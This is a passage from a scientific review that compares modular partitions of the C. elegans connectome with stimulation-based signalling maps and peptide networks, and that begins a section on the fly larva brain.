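| Pan and colleagues | 279 neurons | Chemical synapses only, unweighted | Spectral | 2 | 0.349 | 0.192 |
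| Pan and colleagues | 279 neurons | Gap junctions only, weighted | Spectral | 15 | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Sohn and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, weighted | Random search that keeps left-right pairs together | 5 | 0.490 | 0.283 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, unweighted, no direction | Spectral | 4 | 0.402 | – |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, unweighted, no direction | Louvain | 5 | 0.411 | – |
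| Pavlovic and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, unweighted, no direction | Block model | 9 | – | – |
| Emmons | 473 neurons and muscles | Both kinds, weighted by synapse size | Spectral | 10 | 0.517 | – |

The $Q$ values in different rows can't be compared directly. Gap junctions alone give the highest $Q$ in the table, 0.657, but randomised versions of that network reach 0.519, a margin of only 0.138. The combined network has a lower $Q$ but a much wider margin over chance, 0.233. Every version that Pan and colleagues tried had a higher $Q$ than its randomised counterparts, so the worm's wiring is more modular than expected from the neurons' numbers of connections.

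The number of modules is much less secure. Randomised versions of Pan and colleagues' main network split into 4.9 modules on average, so a count of five or six is not evidence of modular structure. Using the same algorithm on the same worm, they found anywhere from 2 to 15 modules, depending on which contacts they included and whether they weighted them. Emmons's count of ten also depends on including muscles, since three of the modules are built around small groups of muscles for egg laying and defecation.

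Pan and colleagues regard the three modules from their second algorithm as a coarser version of the six. The normalised mutual information between the two partitions was 0.496. This measure is 1 when two partitions are identical and 0 when knowing a neuron's module in one gives no information about its module in the other. If each of three equal modules had split into two equal halves, the usual formula would give about 0.76, so the three-module partition also puts some of the boundaries in different places.

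### What recurs and what moves

The pharynx separates cleanly when researchers include it, and Emmons's partition puts all the pharyngeal neurons and muscles in one module. Only one pair of neurons connects the pharynx to everything else, so this result is a check on the algorithm but hardly a discovery.

Motor neurons of the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the belly, also tend to fall in the same module. They dominate one of Pan and colleagues' modules, and 90% of the 55 neurons in one of Sohn and colleagues' modules are motor neurons. In Emmons's analysis, the largest group of body muscles shares a module with the neurons that drive them.

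The other stable groups each centre on a kind of sense organ. Both Sohn and colleagues' and Emmons's partitions group the head neurons that detect chemicals with the interneurons they contact first, such as AIA and AIY. About 70% of the neurons in one of Pavlovic and colleagues' blocks are head sensory neurons for chemicals and temperature. Emmons points out that White and colleagues had already described groups roughly like the three head modules in 1986, without an algorithm.

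The neurons that change modules most between partitions are also some of the best studied. The command interneurons (usually AVA, AVB, AVD, AVE and PVC) run along the ventral cord and drive the motor neurons that push the worm forwards or backwards. Sohn and colleagues' partition puts most of them in a module with touch sensors and some motor neurons. Pavlovic and colleagues' spectral and Louvain partitions mix them with motor neurons, while their block model separates them, along with DVA and PVR, into two blocks of six neurons each.

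The neurons in these two blocks are hard to place using modularity because they connect densely to each other and to motor neurons, which connect only sparsely among themselves. The six neurons of AVA, AVB and PVC all connect to one another, and each has about 74 partners by the model's estimate. Pavlovic and colleagues call the two blocks a core, which corresponds almost exactly to the worm's rich club, a set of well-connected neurons that are also densely connected to each other. Their block model does not correct for degree, so it was likely to separate the best-connected neurons. That seems acceptable here, because having exceptionally many connections is part of what makes these neurons unusual.

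AVE is a smaller but more encouraging case for modules. Sohn and colleagues and Emmons both group it with head neurons, apart from the other command interneurons. Emmons notes that it contacts only the motor neurons at the front of the worm, and Sohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which killing the AVE pair alone left movement intact. But the block model groups AVE with AVD.

The partitions agree least where new information would be most useful. About 65% of the neurons in one of Pavlovic and colleagues' blocks have no known function. This block corresponds fairly well to one spectral module, but its members are spread across all five Louvain modules. None of the three partitions closely matches the established anatomical groups, neuron types or cell classes, with an adjusted Rand index that never exceeds 0.26.

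Some boundaries between modules may come from gaps in the data. The wiring data that Pavlovic and colleagues used are partial or missing for 39 of the 302 neurons, including 21 of the 75 motor neurons for locomotion, and are most incomplete towards the tail. The block model and Louvain both separate the front motor neurons from the rear ones, but Pavlovic and colleagues say they can't tell whether a more complete map would keep that split.

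### How arbitrary the boundaries are

In a drawing that places strongly connected cells near each other, many of the ten modules have no visible gap between them. Emmons warns that the exact boundary "may be quite arbitrary" and sensitive to particular connections. For example, the algorithm put the two SIAD neurons in one module and the closely related SIAV and SIB neurons in another, but Emmons doubts that this reflects any difference in function. The algorithm also separated the left and right members of the AIM pair.

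Sohn and colleagues tried to remove this kind of error with their left-right rule. Most pairs do the same job on both sides of the body, yet the spectral and Louvain methods separated 8 and 9 of the 93 pairs, respectively. Sohn and colleagues ran more than 10,000 searches with the rule, and the highest-scoring partitions differed by only 0.122 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible difference). The rule barely lowered $Q$, which was 0.490 compared with Pan and colleagues' 0.491.

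This is a sensible way to choose among near-ties because it adds a fact about the animal that the score does not include. However, the symmetry of the result is then no longer evidence for the modules. The rule also does not solve Emmons's SIAD problem. SIADL and SIADR share a module, so that partition satisfies the rule for those cells but still separates classes that probably belong together.

### Position, ancestry and the cost of wire

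Pan and colleagues asked whether something simpler than function could account for their six modules. They first looked at the positions of cell bodies along the worm. Positions differed between modules overall, but the modules were spread out, and 7 of the 15 pairs showed no significant separation. The worm's ganglia, which are clusters of neighbouring cell bodies, also made poor modules. Partitioning the network into the ganglia and the ventral cord gave a $Q$ of only 0.203.

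Ancestry did not explain the modules any better. Biologists know the sequence of cell divisions that produces every neuron in the worm, so Pan and colleagues could count the divisions separating any two neurons from their last common ancestor. Neurons in the same module were only slightly more closely related than neurons in different modules, and for two modules there was no detectable difference.

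Pan and colleagues also tested wire length, using random networks in which every neuron kept its place and its number of connections. For each network they measured the total length of wire and how many steps it takes to get from one neuron to another. Networks with shorter paths need more wire, but random networks with paths as short as the real worm's used much less wire than the worm does. The result was the same whether they counted a separate wire for every connection, which overestimates the total length, or only the distance from each neuron to its farthest partner, which underestimates it.

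They conclude that the need to process information probably shapes the wiring. They reach this conclusion by elimination, but they ruled out only the explanations they tested. They also measured distances between cell bodies, which are a poor guide to where worm neurons meet. Most of these neurons make all their contacts along one or two long fibres, and many fibres run nearly the whole length of the body. Two neurons with distant cell bodies can therefore have fibres that lie side by side in the head.

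In *A multiscale brain map derived from whole-brain volumetric reconstructions*, Brittin, Cook and colleagues (2021) recorded every place where two neurons touch in the nerve ring, the dense band of fibres in the head that serves as the worm's main centre. They reconstructed the ring in one adult and one older larva, and counted the left and right sides separately to get four samples. About 40% of the contacts appeared in all four. A simple model fits this pattern if development specifies 44% of the contacts and each of these forms 95% of the time, while each of the others forms by chance 25 to 30% of the time. Synapses fit a similar model. A partition of one worm's wiring therefore partly reflects chance connections.

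To find groups of fibres that run together, Brittin and colleagues randomly varied the contact areas by about as much as they differ between samples. They made 1,000 varied versions of each of three datasets: the adult, the larva and the contacts common to all four samples. They then ran the Louvain method on every version. Five neighbourhoods kept appearing, which they named anterior, lateral, sublateral, avoidance and taxis (movement towards or away from a stimulus). Seven cell classes, including AVA from Pavlovic and colleagues' core, changed neighbourhood between the three datasets, so Brittin and colleagues left them unassigned. Their approach is more careful than reporting the best partition of a single animal.

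Brittin and colleagues then built a map with three layers: sensory neurons, a layer that mostly keeps the modules separate, and a layer that joins them. The map accounts for 78% of the synaptic contacts that all four samples share. That figure includes the connections among all the modules in the last layer, so it doesn't measure how separate the modules are.

These neighbourhoods partly answer Pan and colleagues' puzzle. Neurons can form synapses only where they touch, so some of the modularity in the wiring must come from which fibres run together. But the neighbourhoods don't explain why those fibres run together, which could be because they need to communicate. One could use a stricter null model than Pan and colleagues', rewiring the worm only between fibres that touch, and measure how much modularity remained.

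### Modules with a direction

Much of the worm's wiring leads one way, from sense organs through interneurons to motor neurons. Pan and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues scored their partitions with a version of modularity that takes direction into account. In the notation used for $Q$ earlier, with $d_s^{\text{out}}$ and $d_s^{\text{in}}$ for the edges that leave and enter the nodes of module $s$, it is

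$$Q=\sum_s\left(\frac{l_s}{L}-\frac{d_s^{\text{out}}\,d_s^{\text{in}}}{L^2}\right).$$

This score still rewards groups whose members connect to each other, which can go badly wrong on a one-way chain. Suppose three sensory neurons each contact two interneurons, and both interneurons contact three motor neurons, giving twelve edges. Grouping the sensory neurons with the interneurons and leaving the motor neurons as a second module gives

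$$Q=\frac{6}{12}-\frac{12\times 6}{144}=0.$$

The best possible partition scores 0.125. It puts one interneuron with the sensory neurons and the other with the motor neurons, although the two interneurons have exactly the same connections.

Neuroscience News' *Bimodularity Adds Direction to Social and Neural Network Maps* describes a method for directed networks developed by Alexandre Cionca, Dimitri Van De Ville and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each module is a pair of groups, one that sends and one that receives, instead of a single group of nodes. The method applies singular value decomposition, a relative of the eigenvector calculation in the spectral algorithm, to the table of actual minus expected edges. This gives each neuron separate scores as a sender and as a receiver, and the method then clusters the edges instead of the neurons. In the chain, one pair would be sensory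 neurons sending to interneurons, and the other would be interneurons sending to motor neurons. Each pair holds half of the edges, compared with a quarter expected by chance, so the same subtraction, summed over both pairs, gives 0.5. The interneurons stay together and appear in both pairs.

In the worm's wiring, the method found feedforward loops in the systems that move the head and body. In a feedforward loop, one group contacts a second group directly and also through a third. Cionca suggests that the intermediate steps could point to causal pathways. These pathways are good candidates, but only an experiment that stimulates or removes the neurons can confirm them. EPFL's announcement says the result "perfectly lines up with the anatomical data", which is hard to take literally because three earlier partitions matched the worm's anatomical groups poorly.

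### Predictions about unstudied neurons

Emmons estimates that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron are still largely unknown. If modules are functional units, the module an interneuron belongs to should give clues to its function, and several of the studies tried to use modules this way.

Pan and colleagues looked for neurons with many connections both inside and outside their own module. Of the 23 they found, 20 belonged to circuits that experiments had already identified. Another, DVA, had recently been found to affect how strongly a worm backs away from a tap. The last two, AVKL and SMBVL, had no known role, and Pan and colleagues predicted that they would prove important. Later evidence fits this prediction fairly well. Emmons describes SMB as part of a circuit for turning and AVK as one of the best-connected neurons in the network of peptide signals.

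It is much less clear that the prediction worked because of the modules. Pan and colleagues found that most command interneurons still looked like hubs after they scrambled the wiring, because these neurons have so many connections. A fair comparison would be with the 23 best-connected neurons, chosen without using modules. The prediction also includes only the left neuron of each pair, which looks more like the result of one neuron just crossing a threshold than a real difference between the two sides of the worm.

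Sohn and colleagues used module membership to suggest what individual neurons do. ADA, an unstudied neuron, shares a module with the chemical sensors, so they suggested that it may help to sense chemicals. By the same logic, IL2 may sense touch. But Pavlovic and colleagues' partition puts ADA in a block they tentatively label "escape/avoidance", apart from most of the chemical sensors, so the same reasoning would suggest a different function for ADA. Sohn and colleagues also proposed stimulating neurons in one module to see whether signals reach another. Researchers have since done experiments of this kind, and *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network (2024)* reports that modules in the measured signals do not match those in the wiring.

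Emmons suggests that the three modules fed by sensors in the head may each control a different way of searching: moving the nose to explore what is right in front of it, moving the head towards something nearby, and moving the whole body towards something farther away. This could be tested by silencing the third module, which should disturb long-range navigation but not small nose movements. The result might not be clear-cut, though. Emmons had expected the interneurons in each module to combine many inputs into a few outputs, but most have about as many outgoing partners as incoming ones. Thirteen little-studied classes of neurons that run through the ventral cord together connect directly to 59% of all neurons through chemical synapses, and reach 98% in two steps.

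For individual neurons, Emmons relies mainly on their direct partners and the shortest paths from sensors to muscles, but even those can mislead. AVG looks important for movement because it contacts AVA, AVB and PVC, but killing it had little or no visible effect on behaviour. Emmons also notes that the best-known parts of the nervous system are those with good behavioural tests, such as movement towards chemicals. For many interneurons, the main obstacle may be that nobody knows which behaviour to watch.

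### How the touch reflex was explained

The clearest explanation of a worm behaviour is decades old and does not use modules. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) studied how touch makes a worm move. They used electron micrographs to trace the synapses linking six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. They then killed the precursors of particular cells with a laser and watched how worms behaved without those cells.

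The touch circuit has two branches. One makes the worm back away from a touch on the front of its body, and the other makes it move forwards after a touch on the rear. Removing either the ALM touch receptors or the interneuron AVD stops the front response, and removing either the PLM receptors or the interneuron PVC stops the rear one. AVD and AVA promote backward movement through the class A motor neurons, and PVC and AVB promote forward movement through class B.

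Sohn and colleagues' partition matches this circuit well by the lowest standard, since one module contains ALM, PLM, AVD, PVC, AVA and AVB. Across the 84 neurons they could assign to functional groups, the partition was also much closer to those groups than random partitions with modules of the same sizes.

But the module puts both branches together, so it does not show that losing ALM would abolish one response and losing PLM the other. Sohn and colleagues' partition also fails to separate the motor neurons for forward and backward movement. It splits them between two modules, and the mostly motor one contains 13 of the 21 class A neurons and 12 of the 18 class B neurons, nearly the same share of each. Pavlovic and colleagues' blocks do not separate forward from backward either. The modules therefore do not capture the distinction that matters most for the behaviour, which tracing the synapses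 from ALM and PLM would reveal almost at once.

The circuit does not fully account for touch. Emmons calculates that only 32% of the touch receptors' chemical output, and 11% of their gap-junction connections, go to the command interneurons. The receptors also connect to PVR, which contacts RIP, the pair of neurons that leads into the pharynx. This path may explain why touching a worm can stop it pumping food, as earlier experiments had shown.

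## The worm's signals: modules compared with measured activity

If the modules in the worm's wiring are functional units, a signal from one neuron should spread mainly to others in the same module. Until recently, nobody could check this across the whole head. In 2021, a new strain of worm whose neurons carry identifying colours let researchers name each neuron in a recording. The researchers found no correlation between the recordings and the connectome, and a second team got the same result a year later, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. But those recordings covered only neurons that were active on their own, and correlated activity does not show which neuron affects which.

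Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, instead stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time. Two later studies of their data, from the same laboratory, reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that modules in the signals hardly match modules in the wiring, and the other found that the wiring predicts the signals well.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

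Every neuron in these worms carried two kinds of added protein. One kind was light-sensitive and let a laser activate the cell, and the other glowed more brightly as calcium rose inside it. Calcium rises when a neuron becomes active, so the glow is a slow, indirect measure of activity. The team held an awake worm still under a microscope and aimed a laser pulse of up to half a second at one neuron while imaging the whole head twice a second. Thirty seconds later they targeted another neuron, which a computer usually picked at random.

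A session lasted up to 40 minutes and allowed at most 80 stimulations, too few to cover the 188 neurons in the head. The team therefore pooled data from 113 worms. The pooled map covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about 66% of the possible pairs. The team measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

To decide whether neuron B responded to neuron A, Randi and colleagues compared B's calcium after a pulse to A with recordings made without any stimulation. The test accepted 1,310 pairs (6%), at a threshold where about one in twenty accepted pairs would be a false positive. A separate test looked for pairs whose response was reliably close to zero. Many pairs passed neither test, so Randi and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. About 11% of the signalling connections they found were inhibitory. This figure is probably also too low, because inhibition shows up only in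 a neuron that is already active.

The worms also crawled more slowly than ordinary worms. On the drug that switches on the light-sensitive proteins, they moved at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signals may differ from those of ordinary worms too.

### How well the wiring predicted the signals

Neuron pairs with a direct contact responded more often than pairs two steps apart, and responses became still less likely as the shortest route grew longer. Responding pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart. But a large fraction of pairs with a direct contact reliably failed to respond, so the wiring diagram does not reliably show which neurons drive which.

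A synapse count describes only the direct route between two neurons, but a measured response combines the effects of every route. To make the comparison fairer, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took synapse counts from four connectomes, inferred from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits, and used timescales from earlier models. They then injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and recorded the peak response of all the others.

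Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but the fit over all pairs was very poor. The simulation's $R^2$ was below 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than giving every pair the average response.

Some of the error could have come from wrong connection strengths and signs. The sensory neuron AFD, for example, can inhibit its partner AIY through glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. So the team adjusted the strength and sign of every existing connection to fit the measurements, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor. According to the study's preprint, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the team simplified the fitting by treating the network as linear and at steady state, then used the fitted strengths in a simulation that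 assumed neither. A different fitting method might therefore have done better with the same wiring.

The team also tried to predict which neurons' activity rises and falls together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts gave poor predictions and the simulation somewhat better ones. The measured responses gave the best predictions, especially when only six neurons drove the activity, though the team had picked those six because they gave the best match.

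### Signals that bypass the synapses

Some of the mismatch comes from extrasynaptic signalling, in which molecules drift between neurons along routes that a wiring diagram leaves out. Neurons release peptides and monoamines from packets called dense-core vesicles with the help of a protein called UNC-31. Worms with a defective *unc-31* gene lose most of this signalling but should keep their ordinary synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 such mutants. Many connections survived, but a smaller share of pairs responded than in the other worms. The remaining signals fitted the anatomical simulation better, although the fit was still poor.

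The neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses, is a clear example. The simulation predicted that URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly in non-mutant worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. The three neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four connectomes.

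The team then found 53 pairs that responded in the original worms and were reliably silent in the mutants. These are only about 4% of the 1,310 signalling connections, but the search would miss any pair that communicates through both synapses and peptides. Signals between the 53 pairs travelled about as fast as the rest. One of these pairs runs from AVDR to AVDL, the right and left members of the AVD class in the touch circuit. Three of the four connectomes show no contact between them, and the fourth shows only a very weak gap junction. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that the search assumes the mutation damages nothing except the release of these vesicles.

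Also in 2023, Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez, William Schafer and colleagues mapped the possible peptide routes across the whole nervous system in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Like Bentley and colleagues, they matched peptides with receptors using gene expression. The Transmitter reports that a neuron has, on average, more peptide connections than synaptic ones. Another article in The Transmitter describes four main clusters in the peptide network: sensory, motor, hub and peripheral. The hub cluster is the only link between the sensory and motor clusters. Schafer suggested in UKRI's *First wireless map of worm's nervous system revealed* that peptide networks may process information differently from synaptic ones.

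A partition of the synaptic wiring leaves all of this out, but the peptide map can't simply fill the gap, because a matching peptide and receptor show only that a signal is possible. The older map by Bentley and colleagues, which matched 15 peptides with 12 receptors, has the same limitation. Peixoto points out in *celegans_extrasynaptic* that it also links neurons however far apart they are. The two lines of evidence agree about AVD, which is among the 25 best-connected neurons in the peptide map and appears often among the 53 pairs.

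### Twenty modules in the wiring and six in the signals

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues used a degree-corrected block model to partition both the wiring and the signals of the same 188 head neurons. In the wiring, they counted two neurons as connected if the pair shared at least one contact in any of four connectomes. In the signals, they counted neuron A as connected to neuron B if B responded reliably to A, and they treated unmeasured pairs and pairs with unclear results as unconnected.

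| | Wiring | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible connections present | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Modules | 20 | 6 |
| Neurons in the smallest and largest module | 1 and 20 | 17 and 47 |
| Odds that left and right partners share a module | 38 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Neurons in the rich club | 15 | 16 |
| Net direction from sensory to motor neurons | Yes | Not detectable |

The adjusted Rand index between the signalling and wiring partitions was 0.105, barely above the 0 expected from unrelated partitions. The different numbers of modules did not explain the low agreement, because forcing both networks into six modules lowered the index to 0.002, and forcing both into twenty lowered it to 0.014. Only seven of the 120 possible pairings of a signalling module with a wiring module overlapped more than expected by chance.

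The pharynx was the exception. All 20 of its neurons form one wiring module, and 15 of them belong to a 17-member signalling module. The pharynx was also the easiest part to separate in earlier partitions of the wiring. But it is less isolated in the signals than in the wiring. Its neurons send more signalling connections than they receive, so they may broadcast information about feeding to the rest of the head.

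Some of the other groups that recur in the wiring are split up in the signals. The wiring partition groups many of the head's chemical sensors with AIA and AIY, the interneurons they contact first, as Sohn and colleagues and Emmons had also found. In the signals, most of these sensors are in the largest module, with AVA, AVD and AVE, the command interneurons for backward movement, while AIA and AIY are in two other modules. The wiring partition separates AVE from AVA and AVD. However, the largest signal module also contains AVBR, one of the pair that drives forward movement. Neither partition separates the neurons for forward movement from those for backward movement, the distinction that mattered most in the touch reflex.

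The signalling modules still have some biological meaning, although their boundaries differ from those of the wiring modules. Five of the six contain more sensory neurons, interneurons or motor neurons than chance would predict.

The rich clubs of the wired and signalling networks also barely overlap, sharing only the neurons AVEL and AVER. Across all the head neurons, the number of wired connections had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of signalling connections. The wired club consists mostly of interneurons, while the signalling club has similar numbers of sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons.

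Dvali and colleagues checked whether these differences arose because the wiring network was denser. When they raised the threshold for a wired connection until both networks had a density of 3.3%, the wiring still had 16 modules. They then kept the original wiring and relaxed the test for signals until the densities matched at about 9%. This again gave six signalling modules, although nearly a fifth of the connections found by the relaxed test may be false. They also tried stricter thresholds for both networks. The pharynx matched in every version, and AVEL and AVER remained the only neurons in both rich clubs.

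### Why signals along wires can still regroup neurons

The two partitions could differ even if every signal ran along a wire. Suppose each neuron simply adds up its inputs, and let $W_{ij}$ be the strength of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. Once the activity has settled, the total effect of stimulating $i$ on $j$ is the corresponding entry in

$$T=W+W^2+W^3+\dots$$

The entry for $i$ and $j$ in $W^2$ is $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{kj}$, the sum over all two-step routes between them, and $W^3$ does the same for three-step routes. The series converges if the contributions of longer routes shrink fast enough. A connectome shows roughly which entries of $W$ are nonzero, whereas a stimulation experiment measures something closer to $T$.

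One neuron's direct and indirect effects on another can cancel. Suppose neuron 1 excites neurons 2 and 3 with strength 0.5 each, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with strength −1. The total effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so neuron 2 shows no measurable response to neuron 1, even though a working synapse connects them.

Longer routes can also merge modules. Suppose three sensory neurons each contact the same two interneurons, which both contact the same ten motor neurons. The wiring has 26 connections and three obvious groups. If a signal reaches everything downstream, the sensory neurons also affect all ten motor neurons, which makes 56 signalling connections. The sensory neurons and interneurons now have nearly the same targets. Under a simple version of the shortest-description rule, describing the wiring takes about 46 bits with three groups and 88 with the sensory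 neurons and interneurons merged. Describing the signals takes 53 bits with three groups and 46 with the merged group. The largest signalling module in the worm, which includes chemical sensors and command interneurons, could have arisen this way.

Randi and colleagues report that any neuron in the worm can reach any other in at most four wired steps, so real routes are short enough for this to matter.

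Noise probably accounts for some of the difference. The number of times a neuron was observed correlated at 0.71 with its number of signalling connections. Dvali and colleagues show that this cannot explain the whole rich club, but it could still move neurons between modules. For instance, the left and right members of both AVB and ADF fall into different signalling modules, and both classes are among those that glowed too dimly to record easily. Dvali and colleagues suggest that the symmetry is weaker for a biological reason, because responses reflect left-right differences anywhere along a signal's route as well as in gene expression. One way to distinguish noise from biology would be to split the 113 worms in half, partition each half's signals separately and compare the partitions. If the halves agreed poorly with each other, the index of 0.105 between signals and wiring would be much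 weaker evidence of a real difference.

### The wiring as a good predictor

Wiring can be informative about activity even where direct contacts between neurons are not. In 2022 Kerem Uzel, Saul Kato and Manuel Zimmer compared the worm's connectome with its correlated neural activity. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, they found that hub neurons and "non-local" features of the wiring were strongly associated with correlations across the brain. A non-local feature depends on more than the contact between two neurons, such as whether both receive input from the same cells. When the team inhibited several hubs at once, the brain-wide correlations broke down.

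This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that wiring hubs and signalling hubs are mostly different neurons, because the experiments measured different things. Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time in worms that had little spontaneous activity under the dim imaging light, so a neuron that coordinates ongoing activity would have had little to coordinate. Sophie Dvali suggested to The Transmitter that some well-connected neurons may be active only in certain contexts or internal states.

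Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, fitted a new model to the stimulation data, in which each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity plus random noise. The weights could take any value where the worm has a synapse and were fixed at zero elsewhere. They then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of worms not used in the fitting.

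The model matched the measured responses of individual neurons 92% as well as measurements from different groups of worms matched each other. This is a sensible standard, because no model can predict one group of worms better than the variability between worms allows, but it is easier to meet than an $R^2$ of 1. If responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model would need a correlation of only 0.46 to score 92%. Some of the contrast with the earlier simulation therefore comes from the easier standard, and some probably comes from fitting the dynamics instead of assuming a steady state.

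Comparisons with other models are stronger evidence that the wiring matters. A model with the same number of connections in scrambled places did much worse. According to The Transmitter, a model not constrained by the connectome also did much worse, although it had more freedom to fit the data. Adding connections beyond the real ones did not improve the predictions.

That last result is in tension with the *unc-31* experiments. The easiest way to reconcile them is to suppose that extrasynaptic signals are a small part of the total, though Matthew Creamer told The Transmitter that they may still be very important for particular connections. But the model may also predict some responses correctly through the wrong pathways. Its weights are free, and almost any two neurons have some short wired path between them, so the fitting could strengthen a weak path from RID to URX until it reproduces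 the effect of a peptide. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist outside the study, made a related point, telling The Transmitter that only the model knows where the causality comes from. A good test would be to fit the model to the original worms and then, keeping the weights fixed, predict the mutants' responses.

These findings are consistent with the poor match between modules and measured activity, because a partition into modules discards nearly all of the detail that the model uses. Listing which of the 35,156 possible connections exist among the 188 head neurons takes about 15,600 bits, whereas naming each neuron's module, with twenty to choose from, takes at most about 810. Adding a connection rate for every pair of modules still doesn't show which neuron contacts which. In the touch circuit, those specific connections determine whether the worm backs away or moves forwards.

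The scrambled model does not quite prove that the missing detail matters, because scrambling the wiring would normally destroy its modules too. A better test would shuffle connections only within each pair of modules, which changes the individual partners but keeps the modules and the connection rates between them. If a model with that wiring predicted held-out responses as well as the model with the real wiring, the partition would have kept what matters for predicting them. The RID case and the cancelling routes give some reason to expect it to do worse, since both depend on a few particular connections.

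### Groups that change with the worm's state

Comparing wiring with signals also assumes that the worm has one fixed signalling network. Randi and colleagues found that stimulating one neuron could produce a response in another on one trial and not the next, and that the strength, timing and sign of the response could also change. They list neuromodulation, plasticity and differences between individual worms as likely causes. A map that averages over 113 worms may therefore contain connections that are rarely active together.

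Recordings from behaving worms show similar flexibility. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded activity across the brain together with several behaviours, then modelled how each neuron's activity relates to behaviour. Some neurons changed what they encoded when the animal's state changed. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) adds that worms can learn within a minute-long trial, so averages over many trials are too coarse to explain changes in behaviour over seconds or minutes.

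One response is to let the modules change over time. *Learning dynamic representations of the functional connectome in neurobiological networks* (2024) describes a method for learning communities of neurons that shift with the worm's behaviour. These communities fit the data more naturally than a fixed partition, but they are harder to test, because a method that can regroup the neurons at every moment has many more ways to match a recording. The method would need to predict the groups in new worms from behaviour alone.

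*Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) keeps the wiring but changes how the routes combine. Its model has five layers (electrical, synaptic, monoamine, peptide and hormonal) whose mixture varies over time. It replaces the sum in $T$ with a rule in which strengths add up along a route and only the strongest route counts. If the strongest route scores 7, the result is 7 however many weaker routes exist. Each of the five networks in the study reduces to a handful of dominant feedback loops, which include well-known circuits and some new candidates. A loop is a more specific hypothesis than a module because its neurons are listed in order and an experimenter can break it at any one of them.

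Andrew Leifer, who led the laboratory's stimulation work, told The Transmitter that he would like to put worms into a particular state, such as hunger, and see how the signals change. Repeating the partition in hungry and well-fed worms would show whether the six signalling modules are a feature of the nervous system itself or appear only in worms lying still under a microscope.

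## The brain of the fly larva: nested modules and known cell classes

A fly larva's brain has about ten times as many neurons as a worm's whole nervous system. Biologists knew the role of many of these neurons before anyone had mapped the rest, so the larva is useful for checking modules against known parts.

The best-known part of the larval brain is the mushroom body, its learning centre. Kenyon cells there encode which stimulus the animal is sensing, dopamine neurons supply a teaching signal, and output neurons pass on the learned value of the stimulus. The lateral horn handles innate reactions. Convergence neurons combine signals from both regions, and descending neurons carry the brain's output to the nerve cord, where most of the motor neurons are.

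### Ninety-three groups of neurons

Winding and colleagues used electron-microscope images of the brain of one six-hour-old female larva. Earlier studies of the same images had traced about a thousand of the brain's neurons, including those of the mushroom body, and they traced the remaining 1,507. About two thirds of the synapses run from an axon to a dendrite, the standard textbook arrangement, but a quarter run from one axon to another.

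The team grouped the neurons by their connections, summarising each neuron's connections as a list of ten numbers. They averaged the lists of matching left and right neurons so that both would land in the same group. A program then split the neurons in two and kept splitting each group as long as two clusters described it better than one and it was not too small. This produced 93 groups.

As in a block model, neurons in the same group can have few connections with one another, like those that relay smells into the brain. Winding and colleagues say their method is better suited to finding neuron types than to finding densely connected modules.

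Neurons in the same group tend to have similar shapes, although the clustering used only connections. They scored 0.80 on a similarity scale where two randomly chosen neurons score 0.5 on average. Winding and colleagues also compared the groups with known labels using Cramér's V, a measure of association that is 1 when each group has a single label. They report 0.62 for cell class and 0.71 for which sense a sensory neuron serves. With 93 groups and about 1,500 left-right pairs, random labels would give roughly $\sqrt{92/1500}\approx0.25$ for cell class.

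A bigger problem is that many of the class labels are based on wiring. Projection neurons are defined by direct input from sensory neurons, lateral horn neurons by input from projection neurons, and convergence neurons by input from both the lateral horn and the mushroom body. An algorithm that groups neurons by their partners was bound to recover some of these classes.

The descending neurons provide a more independent check on the groups, because the clustering used only connections in the brain. A descending neuron's group was associated with the part of the nerve cord its axon reaches (Cramér's V of 0.58), so neurons that probably control different movements tend to receive different input in the brain. Because there are only about ninety pairs of these neurons, chance could account for a fair part of this association.

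### From sense organs to descending neurons

Researchers can count on the map how many synapses separate a neuron from the sense organs. Of about 2,500 brain neurons, 545 receive direct input from the neurons that bring sensory signals into the brain, 1,410 are two synapses away from those neurons, 377 are three away and 16 are four away. Among the descending neurons that reach the nerve cord, 13% are one synapse away, 52% two and 34% three.

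Winding and colleagues simulated whether signals would travel along these routes. In their model, each synapse of an active neuron has a 5% chance of activating its partner, so one neuron needs at least 14 synapses onto another to have a better than even chance of activating it ($1-0.95^{14}=0.51$). A neuron stays active for one step and then switches off for the rest of the run. The team repeated each simulation 1,000 times and counted a neuron as reached if the signal got to it in most runs.

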